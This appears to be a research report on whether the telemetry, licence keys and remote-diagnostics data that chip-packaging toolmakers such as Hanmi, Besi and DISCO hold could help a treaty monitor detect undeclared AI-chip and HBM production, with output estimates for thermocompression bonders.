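# Remote diagnostics, software licences and telemetry in chip-packaging machines as ways to monitor AI chip production

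## Packaging machines and what a monitor would want to know about them

Advanced packaging is the stage of chip manufacturing that joins several chips closely in one package. AI processors depend on it because they have to exchange data with their memory very quickly, which works best when the two sit side by side. This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thinned memory chips wired vertically. Thinning, stacking and joining all need specialised machines, and a fairly small number of companies build them.

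The companies that make packaging machines, known as toolmakers, often stay involved with a machine after selling it. They may diagnose faults over a network, issue the licence keys that let its software run, and record which customer received which serial number. This involvement could help monitor international agreements to limit AI chips, which several groups of researchers have drafted or outlined. Any such agreement needs a monitor, a body that checks whether the parties comply, and one of its harder tasks is finding undeclared production. Toolmakers may already hold some of the information the monitor would need.

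### How a factory packages an AI processor

Processors and memory chips both begin on a silicon wafer, a thin disc that holds many chips. Once the circuits are complete, a grinder thins the wafer from the back, and for some products a polisher then evens out the surface. Very thin wafers break easily, so factories either attach them to a temporary carrier or grind only the middle and leave a thick supporting ring at the edge. *DISCO Corporation, The World Leader In Semiconductor Capital Equipment*, SemiAnalysis' profile of the Japanese company, describes the ring method.

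Next, a saw or a laser cuts the wafer into separate chips. Some factories instead saw partway through the wafer before thinning it, then turn it over and grind the back until the grinder reaches the cuts and the chips separate. According to SemiAnalysis, that sequence takes five DISCO machines, plus blades, grinding wheels and adhesive tape. Blades and wheels wear out, so a factory with a thinning line must keep placing small orders long after it buys the machines.

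A bonder then stacks the memory chips. In HBM production this is usually a thermocompression bonder, which places one chip on another and joins their metal contacts with heat and force. Wang (2026), in *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*, calls these machines critical equipment for HBM. A hybrid bonder instead joins the chips' copper and insulator surfaces directly, without solder. Taller stacks require more accurate bonding, and South Korean suppliers are stepping up research on hybrid bonding for the generations after HBM5 (Daniel, 2026, *South Korean suppliers ramp up hybrid bonding R&D beyond HBM5*). But in October 2026 the South Korean toolmaker Hanmi was still exhibiting a thermocompression bonder for HBM4 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). A monitor that started work now would mostly be looking for thermocompression machines.

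The last main step joins the memory and processor. In the common "2.5D" arrangement, a bonder mounts the processor and several HBM stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects them. Hanmi sells bonders for this step too. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) describes them as combining graphics processors, central processors and HBM in one package. This step can also use flip-chip bonders, which place a chip face down on its base. Wang (2026), in *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5*, reports that Hanmi offers one for AI processors to foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) and contract packaging firms.

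Memory makers normally stack the memory chips, and a foundry or contract packager then packages the stacks with processors. An undeclared packaging line could therefore be either of two kinds of factory. One would turn memory wafers into HBM stacks and would need grinders, saws and many HBM bonders. The other would mount stacks made elsewhere beside processors and would need a different set of bonders.

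### The toolmakers

Seven companies matter most here.

| Toolmaker | Home country | Machines relevant to AI processors |
|---|---|---|
| Hanmi | South Korea | Thermocompression bonders for HBM; 2.5D and flip-chip bonders |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | Thermocompression bonders |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders |
| Besi | Netherlands | Thermocompression, hybrid and flip-chip bonders |
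| EV Group | Austria | Bonders that join whole wafers, permanently or to a temporary carrier |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Bonders that join whole wafers |
| DISCO | Japan | Grinders, polishers, dicing saws and laser saws |

Good market-share figures are scarce. The best recent one is for Hanmi, which held 71.2% of the market for HBM thermocompression bonders in March 2026, according to a survey by the research firm TechInsights, cited by Asia Business Daily. That figure covers only one type of machine, and Hanmi's share may already have changed. *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026) reports that Hanwha Semitech returned to profit in the second quarter of 2026 because of its own thermocompression bonders. The two companies are also in a patent dispute in a Seoul court. For thinning tools, SemiAnalysis described DISCO as the market leader in about 2022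 but gave no percentage.

The chipmakers that run the machines are at least as concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the Taiwanese foundry TSMC at roughly 90% of advanced packaging and the largest of the three HBM makers at about 57% of the HBM market. These are shares of chip packaging and memory production, not of the machine market, where a monitor would deal with different companies in different countries.

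### What the monitor is trying to find out

Suppose an agreement limits how many AI chips each party may produce and requires parties to declare the factories that make them. A party might run an undeclared packaging line. The monitor wants to know whether such a line exists, where it is and how much it produces.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes three ways to produce chips in secret, which also apply to packaging. A party can declare its machines honestly but under-report what they produce, so the monitor needs a count of output. It can install undeclared machines in a declared factory, which the monitor would need a reliable inventory to detect. Or it can build a whole factory in secret, in which case the monitor needs some sign that machines have gone to an undeclared site.

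A hidden packaging line could be useful even without a hidden chip factory to supply it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build unnoticed. If they are right, the chips would have to come from a stockpile, a country outside the agreement, a declared factory that under-reports its output or some other source. The three named sources all seem possible. In each case the chips must still be packaged before anyone can use them, which gives the monitor a second chance to notice.

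A large HBM capacity is also one of the features that distinguish current AI chips from others, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Packaging machines vary a great deal in how strongly they indicate AI chip production. Factories use grinders on all sorts of chips, including power electronics, so an unexplained grinder is weak evidence. An unexplained group of HBM bonders would be much more suspicious. How suspicious depends partly on how many chips each machine can place in an hour, since that determines how many machines a line needs.

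Public sources will not settle these questions. In September 2026 South Korea's *Electronic Times* reported that Hanmi had begun supplying 2.5D bonders to a Taiwanese foundry. Hanmi knows the customer's name and the size of the order, but both were confidential, and the order was apparently just small enough to escape mandatory disclosure, according to 이 (2026), in *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*. Hanmi first showed its 2.5D bonders at a trade fair in Shanghai, so it presumably hopes for customers in China as well as in Taiwan. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Hanmi's warning that demand for HBM bonders could exceed supply from 2027. A shortage would make it harder for a secret buyer to collect many machines quickly, at least from the established suppliers.

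### What existing proposals say about factories and their suppliers

Most published proposals for monitoring chip production rely on inspecting factories and tracking the chips they make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests on-site inspections, and possibly continuous monitoring, to establish how many chips a factory makes and of what kind. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips along the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because the chain is narrow. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes watching for the construction of new factories and restricting critical equipment.

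Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production. Only three include factory inspections, and two include export controls on the equipment that factories use. No category covers data from toolmakers. The categories are broad, so one of them could include a passing suggestion to use such data, but the idea is clearly not prominent in this literature.

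The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have an international technical body coordinate the monitoring of every stage from HBM fabrication to packaging and assembly, along with key inputs, so that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". Parties could transfer AI chips among themselves with a presumption of approval. Transfers of machines for making AI chips would have no such presumption and would each need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, because a factory can keep producing for many years after its owner leaves the agreement. The technical body would track these machine transfers. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

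*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more specific about packaging. It proposes an international register of regulated equipment that would include hybrid bonders and the equipment for producing HBM and for CoWoS, TSMC's 2.5D packaging process. Suppliers would have to make declarations and accept audits and inspections. Tamper-resistant records, backed by barcodes or radio tags on physical parts, would track each transfer. The system would be a compulsory, international version of the delivery records that a toolmaker might keep anyway, so it would show where a machine went but not what it did after it arrived.

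An appendix to Baker's 2023 report comes closest to using data from the machines. To catch under-reporting, it describes new, purpose-built instruments that would measure production from chipmaking machines or their power supply. To catch secret factories, it describes monitoring what factory suppliers sell, with video cameras and gate checks at the most centralised suppliers. Baker presents these measures as an illustration of what methods from nuclear arms control could achieve, and says they are not a policy suggestion. Baker also assumes, in estimating the cost, that a monitor can verify output without interrupting production, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. Data that a machine already records would be attractive for that reason.

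A later report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), proposes seeking information from the suppliers of data centres rather than from toolmakers, since the suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden site. The report lists this among its supplementary mechanisms, which it describes as either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. Toolmakers' data might well belong in the same category.

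None of these works proposes monitoring chip production with the telemetry, licence records or service data that toolmakers already have. One likely reason is that the proposals start from declared factories, where an inspector can examine the machines in person. Toolmakers' data would be most valuable for machines that no inspector knows about. The need is also less urgent while so few companies can make AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking production would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips as smaller factories become a concern.

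### Three channels, four questions

A toolmaker can learn about a customer's factory through three channels. The first is telemetry, the data that a machine records about its state and work and sends elsewhere. The second is software licences, which may require the user to contact the toolmaker to get or renew a key. The third is the toolmaker's records of its installed base, which is all the machines of a type that it has delivered and that are still in use.

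Toolmakers publish little about how remote diagnostics, software licences and telemetry work in bonders and grinders. More is known about how they work in lithography machines (which print circuit patterns on wafers), chip testers and metal-cutting machine tools. Those machines differ from bonders in price, number and how much they depend on their makers for service, so findings about them may not hold for a packaging line.

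For each channel, a monitor should ask which machines it covers, what it reveals, whether the user can falsify it, and whether the user can do without it.

Coverage depends partly on market share. If Hanmi's 71.2% market share were also its share of the machines now in use, a monitor with Hanmi's full cooperation would still miss more than a quarter of HBM bonders. The monitor may also miss machines that are sold second-hand or built by a party's own industry.

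A monitor needs to know whether a machine exists, where it is and what it produces, so each channel should be judged by which of these it reveals. A delivery record can point to an address without showing whether the machine is running. Production data could show that a machine is busy, but not which building it is in or whether the chips it handles are for AI.

Falsification is a serious worry because the user controls the building, the network and the power supply, and may have something to hide. Records kept at the toolmaker's office are harder for the user to alter, but they can still be wrong if the user lied when buying the machine.

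Whether a machine can run without the channel may matter even more. A user who can disconnect a bonder from the network and keep using it as before has no need to falsify anything. A disconnected machine would stand out to the monitor if nearly all honest customers stay connected, but not if many of them disconnect to protect trade secrets.

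## What bonders and grinders record about their own work

A toolmaker or monitor can only receive data that a machine records. Bonders record a lot, because one bad joint can ruin a memory stack and engineers want to know which machine made it and under what conditions. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the specification for a thermocompression bonder, gives an unusually detailed public account of what such a machine records. Besi sells this bonder for stacked memory and 2.5D packages. Besi is not the main supplier of HBM bonders, and Hanmi's machines may record different things. But both companies sell to factories that want much the same data, so the Besi machine is probably a fair guide.

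### From a sensor to the factory's computer

Besi's machine has two bond heads. Each picks up a chip, presses it onto the chip below, heats it to form the solder joints, and cools it. The heads can reach 420 °C, heating by 200 °C per second and cooling by 100 °C per second. The part that holds the chip contains a temperature sensor.

Readings go first to the machine's own computer, which runs Linux. The computer checks them against upper and lower limits, which engineers can set for any process variable. If a reading falls outside its limits, the machine stops and raises an alarm. None of this requires a network, and the machine can store data on a hard disk or a USB drive.

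To reach the factory's production computer, known as the host, the reading normally travels by SECS/GEM, the industry-standard language for chipmaking machines. The name covers several standards from the trade association SEMI. SECS-II defines the messages, GEM defines how a machine should use them, and HSMS carries them over an ordinary computer network. In a webinar on packaging plants, SEMI (2024) described what a machine with a GEM interface can exchange with the host:

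- Status variables describe the current state of the machine's hardware and software.
- Events mark that something has happened, such as the start or end of a job. In an example file from SEMI, one event signals that the machine has gone off-line.
- Alarms warn of a fault.
- Trace reports send chosen status variables repeatedly, so that the host can follow them over time.
- Recipes can travel in both directions. The host can copy a recipe to or from the machine, select one or delete one, and it receives a notice when an operator changes one.

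The 310 °C reading could therefore arrive in a trace report or in the data attached to an event. If it was outside the alarm window, the host would also receive an alarm. But the host may never receive the reading, because GEM lets the chipmaker choose which events and variables the host collects. A factory's own files may hold only a small part of what its machines could send.

GEM also lets the host start, stop and pause the machine. Besi's bonder can also transfer whole files by FTP, an old and simple method. Software called a manufacturing execution system then links the data to particular batches of chips. Critical Manufacturing, which supplies such software, says its software can store a bonder's placement records and track which chips the bonder has used.

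A monitor would need a list of variables and events for each model of machine, because these usually differ between models. Since a revision of GEM in April 2023, the host can get this documentation through the interface itself. The same revision requires machines to report their supplier and serial number, which would help a monitor match a stream of data to a delivery record. However, GEM provides no proof that the serial number, or anything else in a message, is genuine. Machines built to earlier versions may not provide a serial number in this form.

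### How widely packaging plants use these standards

SECS/GEM messages are compact, but engineers increasingly want more data than factories usually collect this way. SEMI has a second set of standards for collecting it, called Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA) or Interface A. EDA lets several programs each collect their own selection of data from a machine at high speed, over channels separate from the one that controls it. A factory might use EDA to send data to fault-detection software, then use SECS/GEM to adjust the machine's settings in response.

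One advantage of EDA over GEM for a monitor is that an EDA connection cannot control the machine, so a chipmaker would not have to worry that the monitor might stop production, accidentally or deliberately. EDA also checks who is asking for data before releasing any. Its main drawback for a monitor is that it provides only live data, so a monitor that connected in June could not retrieve data from May.

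According to SEMI, every machine that wafer factories use for 300 mm wafers (the size used for AI processors and HBM) has a GEM interface, and so do most older machines. SEMI says packaging plants are still expanding from basic GEM to "GEM 300", which adds standards for tracking jobs, wafer carriers and individual wafers, but it gives no percentage for either. EDA has spread slowly even in wafer factories, though SEMI said in 2024 that it was gaining momentum.

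SEMI says packaging is harder to automate because a chip changes form many times on its way through the plant, workers do much of the handling by hand, automation budgets are low, and some toolmakers do not know the standards well.

HBM plants are probably more automated than the average packaging plant. The three companies that make HBM also run wafer factories, where they have used GEM for decades, and their product is expensive enough to justify the effort. A contract packager that joins HBM to processors may be less automated. An undeclared line could be even less automated, since its operator would have good reason to keep few records.

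### Grinders and hybrid bonders

DISCO publishes less about the data from its grinders than Besi does about its bonders. Most of the public detail concerns the DGP8761, which grinds and polishes 300 mm wafers. It can thin them to less than 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), according to DISCO's *Fully Automatic Grinder/Polisher DGP8761*. DISCO's *Training Sign-off Sheet* for the machine's users lists editing recipes, checking and saving log data, and correcting the thickness of finished wafers. A more advanced course, DISCO's *DGP8761 Tier3*, covers a communication link, an optional gauge that measures thickness without touching the wafer, and a "wafer mapping unit". This unit probably detects which slots in a cassette contain wafers and is unrelated to the maps of individual chips that bonders use.

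DISCO's public material does not specify whether the communication link uses SECS/GEM. It probably does, given how widespread GEM is on 300 mm machines in wafer factories. In 2018 the company showed a concept for supervising many machines at once from a phone or computer, described in *Development of a System for Monitoring and Control of Precision Processing Equipment*. The machines would send messages when they started, finished or hit an error, and staff could check the blade's type and wear. Blades are used in dicing saws, so at least part of the concept concerned saws rather than grinders.

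Polishers can produce more detailed data. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* describes a polisher for packaging that monitors the wafer continuously during polishing and adjusts itself to keep the thickness even. It could do this without keeping or sending every measurement.

A thinning tool's records could show how many wafers passed through and how thin they became. This would help estimate the size of a packaging line, but the records, like the grinder itself, give little indication of what the product is. According to DISCO, the current successor to the DGP8761 can thin silicon carbide as well as ordinary silicon.

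Hybrid bonders should eventually provide richer data, which will matter more for later generations of HBM. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* describes a "broad data interface" for monitoring the process, an infrared inspection of each placement inside the machine, and product changeovers that the host can trigger automatically. It does not list individual variables. Applied Materials developed its *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System* with Besi. The system includes software that traces individual chips, and HBM is among its intended uses.

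### Which records would point to HBM

A monitor would not need all of this data. The table sorts the main kinds by what they could reveal, though not every bonder records them all. On Besi's thermocompression bonder, for example, wafer mapping and single-chip tracking are optional. Besi's *Smart Manufacturing*, a leaflet about its whole range, says that the available features depend on the product.

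| Record | What it shows | Does it separate HBM from other products? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on hours | Whether the machine is in use | No |
| Units bonded | How much work it has done | No |
| Chip size | Which products are possible | Partly |
| Layers per stack | How tall the product is | Mostly |
| Recipe name | Whatever the chipmaker called it | Only if the name is honest and informative |
| Recipe contents | Chip layout, and force and heat for each layer | Yes, in most cases |
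| Wafer maps with chip tracking | Where each chip came from and where it went | Yes, in most cases |

The number of layers is the most useful single fact because it can help distinguish HBM from phone chips, which can also pass through a thermocompression bonder. An HBM stack usually has eight or twelve memory chips on top of a base chip, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). The HBM4 standard allows from four to sixteen, according to *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* (Eitan, 2026), a paper from the toolmaker ASMPT. A phone processor would normally need only one or two placements. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* mentions that Huawei experimented with thermocompression bonding for phone chips. Flash memory for phones does come in tall stacks, but factories usually connect those chips with fine wires along the edges, using a different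 machine.

The product most easily mistaken for HBM is probably memory for ordinary servers. Some server modules contain stacks of memory chips with vertical wiring, like HBM. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a presentation by the toolmaker Kulicke & Soffa, lists a Samsung product of this kind alongside SK hynix's HBM in its history of stacked chips. These stacks often have fewer layers than HBM stacks, but the layer count alone might not distinguish the two.

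Chip size would help a monitor work out what a bonder is making. *Reliability Enhancement of 30 μm-Pitch Interconnections via Room-Temperature Laser-Assisted Bonding with Compression* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test chip made to imitate HBM for an experiment on bonding methods. The chip measured 7 by 11 mm and had 27,190 tiny solder contacts. Real HBM chips vary in size, but if a machine stacked twelve chips of about this size, each with tens of thousands of contacts, it would be hard to explain the product as anything but HBM. Besi's bonder accepts chips from 2 to 16 mm across, which is large enough for HBM but too small for the largest AI processors, which measure more than 25 mm on each side. A monitor who found this model would therefore suspect memory stacking more readily than the final joining of memory and processor.

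Wafer maps could provide all of this information. A wafer map is a grid that marks which chips on a wafer are good. The bonder uses it to skip the bad ones, then records where it put each good one. The SEMI standard for these maps, E142, gives each position a height as well as two horizontal coordinates. Twelve chips at the same horizontal position and successive heights are a twelve-layer stack, so a monitor could count stacks without seeing the recipe. According to a SEMI working document, a bonder may also have several readers for wafer identity codes, one for the wafer it builds on and others for the incoming material. If the factory keeps these codes, a monitor could use them to link each stack to the wafers that supplied it.

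There are practical obstacles to using wafer maps. Different production steps may use different coordinate systems, according to Sun's *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*, so maps from two machines may not match until someone converts them. The maps also reveal a chipmaker's yield (the share of its products that work), which it will want to keep from competitors.

Recipes are just as sensitive. Besi's machine can store a separate bonding profile for each layer of a stack, so a recipe for HBM would show the number of layers and the temperatures and forces that the chipmaker spent years refining. A monitor could ask for only the chip dimensions, the number of layers and the number of bonds, which would identify most HBM production while revealing much less about the chipmaker's process.

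The bond count could also come from the temperature sensor in the bond head. In ordinary thermocompression bonding, the head heats and cools once for each chip, so a complete temperature trace contains one peak per bond. If the number of peaks differed from the machine's own count, the monitor would have a reason to look more closely.

### How many processors one bonder could supply

Besi lists a maximum output of 1,000 units an hour for its thermocompression bonder and an uptime of more than 95%. Suppose that each unit is one memory chip and that the machine works at this rate for 95% of every day:

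- 1,000 chips an hour × 24 hours × 0.95 = 22,800 chips a day
- 22,800 chips ÷ 12 layers = 1,900 stacks a day
- 1,900 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per processor = about 237 processors a day

The base chips do not add to the count, because they are still part of a whole wafer when the bonder builds the stacks on them.

This is the most the machine could produce, and real production would be lower for two main reasons. The first is speed. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2022 that an advanced thermocompression bonder places between 500 and 1,000 chips an hour. That estimate covers thermocompression bonding in general. Newer machines for HBM may be faster, but good public figures for them are hard to find. At 500 chips an hour, the machine would complete 950 stacks a day.

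The second is yield. TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) relays Korean press reports that 80% of Samsung's HBM4 was good in August 2026, up from less than 60% in February, and that SK hynix had also reached the 80% range. At 80%, 760 of the 950 stacks are good, enough for 95 processors a day, which is 40% of the figure from Besi's specification.

Heat explains much of the difference in speed. With two heads and 1,000 chips an hour, each head has 7.2 seconds per chip. In an example from Kulicke & Soffa's 2016 presentation, heating and cooling took up 71% of the cycle, and movement and alignment took the rest. Each chip in the example carried a film that fills the gap beneath it. The film becomes sticky when warm, so the head had to cool to 80 °C before it could pick up the next chip. When the company found a way to handle the film at 150 °C,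 output rose by 40%, from 1,236 to 1,726 chips an hour.

Yield is low because errors accumulate. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, an eight-layer stack succeeds about 92% of the time and a twelve-layer stack about 89% (Patel and colleagues make the same argument but give 87% for twelve layers). For 80% of twelve-layer stacks to succeed, about 98.2% of bonds must succeed, assuming that bonding causes all the losses. It probably doesn't, since TrendForce also cites a report that credits much of Samsung's improvement to the memory chips themselves. If the factory finds faulty chips before stacking, the bonder spends no time on them, and the true output would be between 95 and 119 processors.

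Idle time could also lower the figure. Uptime measures how long a machine is fit to work, including any time when it is waiting for wafers or staff are preparing it for another product.

Output could also be much higher, because in some factories the bonder only tacks the chips lightly in place, and another machine then completes the joints of the whole stack together. Kulicke & Soffa estimated that this could raise a bonder's output from 1,700 to 3,500 chips an hour for stacks of four (Garrou 2018, *IFTLE 370 3D-ASIP Part 3*). SK hynix's current process is similar in that it melts the solder for a whole stack in one step, and Patel and colleagues describe it as far more productive than the film process that Samsung and Micron use.

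The last row of the table assumes that the higher rate would also hold for stacks of twelve, which may be optimistic.

| Case | Chips placed per hour | Stacks per day | Good stacks per day | Processors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besi's listed maximum, no losses | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 237 |
| Full bonding, fast, 80% yield | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,520 | 190 |
| Full bonding, slow, 80% yield | 500 | 950 | 760 | 95 |
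| Tacking only, 80% yield | 3,500 | 6,650 | 5,320 | 665 |

The realistic cases differ by a factor of seven, so a monitor who knew only how many bonders a factory had could say little about its output without knowing which process it used. A count of bonds would remove most of this uncertainty. The monitor would then need only the number of layers and an estimate of the yield.

Even in the slow case, very few bonders would be enough to matter. Three machines, each supplying 95 processors a day, could stack the memory for about 104,000 processors a year. At SemiAnalysis' 2022 price of about $1.25 million per machine, they would cost less than $4 million. The line would also need memory wafers that already contain the vertical wiring, and Patel and colleagues call the equipment for that wiring the main bottleneck in converting ordinary memory production to HBM. But a party with a supply of such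 wafers could hide the bonders in a fairly small building, and a monitoring system that missed a few dozen machines could miss more than a million processors a year.

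## Remote connections from toolmakers to factories, and why chipmakers limit them

A bonder's record of its work is of little use to a monitor unless it leaves the factory. The obvious way to send it out is through remote diagnostics, in which a toolmaker inspects or repairs its machine over a network. Chipmakers allow this because the toolmaker's specialists can often find a fault without travelling, and so get the machine working again sooner. But they restrict it heavily because the connection could expose their trade secrets or let in a virus.

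Most of the public evidence is about wafer factories, and much of it comes from companies that sell remote connections. Packaging plants could use the same technology, but it is much less clear how many do.

### How remote diagnostics began

In April 2000 an executive forum at International SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, proposed an "e-diagnostics" programme to halve the cost of supporting machines at customers' factories. According to Burggraaf's *The sudden surge and interest in wafer fab e-Diagnostics*, the consortium defined e-diagnostics as an authorised team from the toolmaker connecting to a machine from outside the factory to monitor it, diagnose faults, and configure and control it.

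The consortium's guidelines had four levels by 2001, which Sako, Yamamoto and colleagues (2003), in *e-diagnostics Technology for Supporting e-manufacturing*, list:

- Level 0 is remote access to the machine, so that the toolmaker's experts can work with staff at the factory.
- Level 1 adds remote operation, performance monitoring, and the collection and storage of data.
- Level 2 adds automatic reports and statistical analysis.
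- Level 3 adds prediction, so that the machine diagnoses itself and gives notice before it fails.

A monitor would learn little from level 0, where data moves only when somebody connects. The higher levels are more useful because they require regular data, as a single snapshot of a machine is not enough to predict a failure.

Sako and colleagues also describe an early system for Hitachi's etching machines, which remove material from wafers. It recorded 2,500 items every half second, or 432 million readings a day, and stored them at the factory. It sent out only the items needed for remote monitoring in real time, but an engineer could download stored files later. Work on e-diagnostics also led to the EDA standards for fast data collection, according to Semiconductor Digest.

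Chipmakers worried about secrecy from the beginning. KLA-Tencor, which makes inspection machines, let each customer decide which of its employees could connect, when, for how long and to what data. Burggraaf reports that a new customer typically took six to nine months to approve the system. Once it was running, KLA-Tencor resolved about 25% of service calls without sending anyone. Howard Ignatius of the toolmaker Electroglas complained of a "Catch 22" at factories that refused remote connections: the toolmaker needed data to fix the problem, but security rules kept the data inside, so an engineer had to travel to the factory to look at it.

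### What happens in a session today

The best-documented remote-connection service is secureWISE, which dates from the early 2000s. In February 2025, PDF Solutions, a software company in California, announced that it would buy secureWISE for $130 million (PDF Solutions, 2025). ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, has used secureWISE since 2005, and the service supports all of ASML's machines, according to *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, a presentation by an ASML engineer (Gerhardt, 2025).

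secureWISE has three main parts. A server at each factory sits between two firewalls, one facing the machines and one facing outward. A private network, separate from the public internet, links these servers to the toolmakers. Engineers at the toolmaker's office connect with a program on their own computers.

Suppose a bonder starts placing chips slightly out of position. The chipmaker reports the fault, and an engineer at the toolmaker logs in. The factory's server checks the engineer's identity and permissions. *secureWISE & Cybersecurity in Semi* (Swanson, 2025) explains that the factory sets these permissions for each user or team. It can allow or forbid viewing and control separately, and it can require someone at the machine to approve either one. ASML's engineers can take control of a screen only if the operator agrees.

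The engineer then sees the machine's display, much as an operator would. With permission, the engineer can also open selected web pages on the machine, chat with the operator, and run commands from an approved list. Most of these commands only check the machine's status. The display might show the recipe in use, so a chipmaker with a sensitive product has a reason to forbid even remote viewing.

If the engineer needs log files, the server copies them to a holding area and scans them for viruses before they leave. The factory can limit these transfers to particular folders or files. Incoming software updates go through the same check.

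The server logs what each user did and when. It can also record whole sessions for later replay, according to Abegglen (2025) in *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*. Toolmakers can keep their own history using the past records of users, sessions and file transfers offered through PDF Solutions' *Business Management Portal* (2025). PDF Solutions, which operates the network, also tabulates all traffic for billing and security, according to Hutchinson (2025) in *SecureWISE Network*.

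If a chipmaker erased its own log, at least two other companies would therefore still have some record of the connection. Those records could show that a particular site had received support for a particular machine, but they would show much less about production. The network encrypts data twice, so PDF Solutions' traffic records probably show when data moved and how much, but not what it contained.

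Swanson describes an optional link between secureWISE and the factory's job-tracking software that would come closer to production data. The factory could use it to open or close remote access according to what the machine is doing. Swanson's diagram also includes an outside business server for "wafer starts monitoring", a count of the wafers entering production. Swanson presents all this as something the product can do and names no factory that does it. A similar count of memory stacks would be very valuable to a monitor.

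### Occasional sessions and continuous feeds

Abegglen distinguishes "episodic" connections, which an engineer opens to solve a problem, from automatic file transfers, which run at set times or after specified events.

A repair session shows that a machine existed and had a fault on a certain day. The log files might also cover the preceding weeks, so one session could reveal a good deal about past use. But a reliable machine may go for months without needing a session, and during that time a monitor could not tell whether it was idle, running normally or disconnected.

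If a toolmaker collects log files every day, a missing file is itself a warning. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* advertises a scheduler that lets toolmakers collect log files daily from all their machines worldwide, along with regular status reports. ASML uses both scheduled and occasional downloads. Gerhardt says that lithography machines need monitoring around the clock and that the amount of machine data has tripled in ten years.

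The total traffic suggests that bulk transfers are common. PDF Solutions said in early 2025 that secureWISE carried "multiple petabytes" a year for more than 190 factories. Even two petabytes would average about 10 terabytes per factory per year, or 29 gigabytes a day, which repair sessions alone would be unlikely to produce. A few data-heavy machines, such as ASML's, probably account for much of the total.

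A monitor would need far less. A daily file giving a bonder's chip dimensions, layers per stack and number of bonds would take up a few hundred bytes. Since secureWISE can already restrict a user to one file, a chipmaker could in principle release only this one. But the monitor would have to rely on the file being accurate, and the permission system does not ensure that it is.

The scheduler could also make later checks harder. PDF Solutions suggests that factories use it to move data into a central store and erase the originals, so that a machine's disk doesn't fill up. An inspector who wanted to compare last year's reports with the data on the bonder's disk might find that the data had already been erased.

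Continuous feeds are probably less common for bonders than for lithography machines. An advanced lithography machine can cost well over $100 million, and a long stoppage can hold up much of a factory. A thermocompression bonder costs a small fraction of that, and a factory with many bonders can keep running when one stops, so there is less reason to watch each one around the clock. But bonding mistakes can destroy expensive memory, and a toolmaker with hundreds of bonders in use could learn a lot by comparing them.

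### How many packaging plants have a connection

In February 2025 PDF Solutions counted more than 190 factories and more than 100 toolmakers. In December 2025 Abegglen gave more than 300 "manufacturing locations", again with more than 100 toolmakers and tens of thousands of machines. Part of the increase may be other kinds of site, since the earlier figure covered only chip factories. However, PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* refers to more than 300 "fabs", the industry's word for wafer factories, so the company may use the two terms loosely.

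In Hutchinson's presentation, the connection counts for the network's eight hubs add up to 431. This roughly matches the number that 300 sites and 100 toolmakers would need if most had one connection each.

Packaging makes up a small but unclear share of the total. Abegglen's slide has a separate figure, "20+", labelled "Including OSATS" (contract packaging and testing firms). The figure could mean 20 packaging plants, 20 packaging companies, or 20 customers of several kinds. Twenty plants would be about 7% of the 300 sites, but 20 companies could have many more plants, because large packaging firms have several each.

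The figure also leaves out packaging that TSMC and the HBM makers do themselves, so their packaging lines could have connections that aren't counted among the OSATs. PDF Solutions says that secureWISE is present in virtually every factory for 300 mm wafers, so these companies probably use it somewhere, but that doesn't show they use it for bonders.

Even in a connected factory, most machines may not be connected. Swanson describes an American foundry with more than 550 connected machines in six factories, an average of about 92 per factory. A large wafer factory usually has several hundred machines and sometimes more than a thousand. If this foundry's factories are of ordinary size, most of their machines were not connected through secureWISE.

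Other services carry some of the remaining data. The consulting and technology company Capgemini has a remote-connection business called Tracces, and Tokyo Electron has a service called TELeMetrics. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing And Advanced Technical Service*, Eyal Shekel of Tokyo Electron explains that the company analyses sensor data over a remote connection to predict when machines will need maintenance and to improve output. Its engineers also connect to machines to read logs or change settings. Tokyo Electron (2025) has since announced Epsira, a broader system that links machines with work at customers' sites. These are the company's own descriptions, and it is unclear from them whether its bonders are covered.

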